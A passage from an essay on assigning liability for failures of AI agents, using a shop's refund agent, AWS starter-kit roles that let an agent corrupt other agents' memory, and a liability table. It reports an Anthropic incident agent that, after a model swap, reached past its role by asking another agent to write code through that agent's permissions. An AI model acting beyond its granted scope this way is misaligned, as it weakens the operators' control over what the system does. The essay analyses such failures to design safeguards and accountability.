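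3. If that party has to bear the loss, it will take the precaution.
4. So that party should bear the loss.

The first premise is too simple, because the cost of a precaution per person depends on how many people it protects. Suppose refunds on wrong orders cost a shop $1,000 a month. A clickable list of items would cost the shop $200 a month and prevent nearly all of them. Retraining the model would cost the provider $100,000 a month and prevent half of them. Retraining would be absurd for one shop, but across 10,000 similar shops it would cost only $10 each. The list would still be worth adding, because it would prevent most of the remaining $500 in refunds for $200.

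The cheapest arrangement may require both parties to take precautions. If one of them bears the whole loss, the other has no financial reason to help. At PocketOS, too, the customer could have used a narrower token and Railway could have delayed every deletion. The principle therefore works better when applied to each precaution than to a whole failure. Whoever can take a precaution most cheaply should be responsible for it and should pay for the losses caused by omitting it.

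### Unsafe defaults and the word "misconfiguration"

The second premise is a problem when a product ships with unsafe default settings. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on the access roles that a starter toolkit for AWS's AgentCore created automatically. One role let an agent read or corrupt the memory of any other agent in the same account if it knew the memory's identifier. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, AWS replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system".

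According to AWS, a shop that used the toolkit's role in production misconfigured its own agent. This is partly fair, since a starter kit is meant to get a trial running quickly and a professional should check permissions before going live. But AWS knew how the role worked and could narrow the template once for everybody. Otherwise each customer has to find and fix the problem separately. AWS has also observed that developers often give agents their own administrator credentials or even production roles, so it could expect customers to keep whatever broad access was available.

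Who bears the loss from a misconfiguration should therefore depend on how it arose. If the shop turned a safe setting off, the loss should normally be the shop's. If the shop only failed to notice that the supplier had left an unsafe setting on, the supplier could probably have prevented the loss more easily. A prominent warning brings the second case closer to the first, but only if it reaches the person who puts the agent into service.

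A supplier can ship the refund tool switched off until somebody sets a refund limit. This works even if the supplier doesn't know what each customer needs, which is a reasonable concern because the right limit for a furniture shop would be far too high for a bookshop.

### Customers who can't inspect the model

The third premise is that the party bearing the loss can do something about it. The shop can't examine how its model was trained or predict from the model's parameters how it will read a customer's message, so it may seem unfair to make the shop pay for the model's mistakes.

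Clinton describes how much an agent's behavior can change when its deployer replaces only the model. Anthropic runs an agent that helps with security incidents and can read logs, post in Slack and draft a report. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, changing nothing else. During an incident, the agent noticed that it had already found the cause and that no human had arrived, so it asked another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. The existing controls held because a person reviewed the fix before it reached production, but nobody had planned for the agent to act through the other agent's permissions.

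Anthropic could study that behaviour closely because it makes the model. An outside customer would have only the logs and its own tests. But the shop knows which refunds were wrong, and it can run the new model on a few hundred old cases before switching. The model provider can't run that test because it has neither the cases nor the right answers.

Each party should therefore take the precautions it has the information to take. The model provider should announce version changes, report known weaknesses and measure general tendencies, such as going beyond the assigned task. CoSAI asks for much of this, including model cards and the results of adversarial tests. The shop should repeat its own tests whenever the model changes. If the provider swaps the model without notice and wrong refunds double, the provider should be held responsible for at least part of the increase. But the shop is responsible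 for the loss if the provider gave notice and the shop skipped its tests.

Some losses fall on the customer rather than on the shop or its suppliers. If the $80 refund goes to a card she has cancelled, she may spend an hour on the phone to recover it. The shop and its suppliers have too little reason to prevent this unless she complains, leaves or has a legal claim. The principle gives the right incentives only if someone counts her time as part of the loss.

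### Chains of agents across companies

The party that could most easily have prevented a failure is harder to identify when agents from different companies work together. In the forfeited holding deposit case, that party was the letting agency, which could have listed the required documents before it took the money. But the user's assistant made the payment, and a security monitor ended the process. Bhatia and Neuman ask who would legally have to carry out a compensating action if the user's agent had issued the instructions for it and the agency's agent had caused the failure. They regard this question as unsettled. A permission token cannot settle it because it concerns contracts and liability.

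Bhatia and Neuman also doubt that one company can pass its judgement of an action to another. Suppose the user's assistant sends a request with a score of 0.9 for how well it matches the user's intent. The agency's agent can trust the score blindly, try to repeat the assessment without the conversation behind it, or ask for the conversation, which might reveal private information. They argue that a bare score is worse than none if the receiver trusts it, because it looks like a fact that somebody has checked. A receiver that can't assess the score should not act on it.

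This matters for blame as well as for safety. If the agency relies on the score and the request turns out to be wrong, each company can claim that it trusted the other. A simple rule would avoid much of this: each company answers to the party it dealt with, then recovers the money from whichever supplier or partner caused the loss. If the agency had misled the user about the documents, she would claim against it without having to prove which company's model or platform was at fault. Shops already handle defective goods from a manufacturer in a similar way. The rule fails if the company in the middle goes bankrupt or its contract rules out a claim.

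### When mistakes become cheap to undo

Recovery mechanisms may also make people less careful about preventing mistakes. Bhatia and Neuman call this a moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk when somebody else bears the consequences. Developers want to interrupt users less often, so if the platform can quietly reverse mistakes, they may let the agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wants.

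Less caution can be right when mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose stopping a correct refund costs a shop $1 and letting a wrong one through costs $99. By the formula for a judge's threshold, the shop should stop any refund with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If easy reversal cuts the $99 loss to $4, the threshold rises to 20%, and the shop is right to interrupt its customers less.

A developer who leaves out part of the loss will set the threshold too high. Suppose each reversed refund also costs the customer $20 in time and trouble. The full loss is then $24, and the threshold should be 4%. A developer who counts only the shop's $4 will let through refunds with a 4% to 20% chance of being wrong, and customers will bear most of the loss when those refunds are reversed.

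Nobody has measured whether this happens with agents. Bhatia and Neuman present it as a hypothesis and note that researchers still dispute the same effect for seat belts and better brakes. The possibility is no reason to give up snapshots or delayed deletion, because losing a production database is far worse than a slight decline in caution.

Their remedy is to record every reversal permanently and lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, even if no harm remains. They compare this to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses. Recording reversals is a good idea, but the automatic penalty is more doubtful. Aviation schemes commonly protect people who report near misses, because people who expect punishment keep quiet. A developer whose agent loses reputation with every reversal might likewise avoid triggering reversals. The shop could instead count reversals each month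 and take the customers' trouble into account when it sets its threshold.

### The refund agent, property by property

The table below assumes that the shop built the agent on a cloud company's platform with a model provider's model. In every row, the shop answers to its customer first. The last column shows who should ultimately bear the loss if the precautions above are assigned according to cost and information. Existing contracts may well assign the loss differently.

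| Property | Who can enforce it | Who must specify it | Who answers when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses only the tools and data it has permission for | The platform | The shop, which grants the access | The cloud company if the gate lets a forbidden call through or ships with unsafe defaults; the shop if its grant was too wide |
| Refunds stay within $200 per order and $1,000 per day | The platform, if it sees every refund and keeps the totals | The shop | The cloud company if its gate miscounts; the shop if the rule is wrong or leaves out a tool such as `store_credit` |
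| The agent can't reach credentials or change its own controls | Whoever runs the sandbox and the credential store | The cloud company for its own systems; the shop for anything it hosts itself | Whoever ran the part that failed |
| The shop can restore its stored data | The operator of the data store | The shop, which decides what to keep and for how long | The operator if it loses a snapshot or lets one command delete every copy without warning; the shop if it chose to let the agent delete its backups |
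| The shop can offset a wrong payment | The payment company, on the application's instruction | The shop, within the payment company's terms | The shop for a missing or wrong instruction; the payment company if it executes a correct one wrongly |
| Emails and other irreversible effects wait until the task is ready | The platform | The shop's developers, who classify each tool | The shop if it classified a tool wrongly; the cloud company if the platform releases an effect too early |
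| A refund matches the item in the customer's complaint, where she has clicked on it | The platform, by running the shop's verifier | The shop's developers | The shop if the verifier is missing or wrong; the cloud company if the platform skips it |
| The agent picks the right item from a typed message | Nobody with certainty; the model's judgement and a second model as judge can make errors rarer | The shop, which defines a correct refund and tests the agent on its own cases | The shop; the model provider for errors that follow from an unannounced change or a false claim about its model |
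| The agent does only what the customer asked for | The platform in part, through narrow tools; the model's conduct for the rest | The shop for its own rules; the model provider for general conduct | The shop for the limits it left out; the model provider for known habits it didn't disclose |
| The agent reports truthfully what happened | The platform for recorded events, with a status line from the log; the model for everything else | The shop | The shop, as in the Air Canada case; the model provider in part if it concealed a known tendency to make false reports |
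| A person decides the doubtful cases | The platform can make the agent wait for an answer, but can't make the person read the request | The shop, which chooses the cases and the workload | The shop, and not the employee who had fifty other requests to approve |
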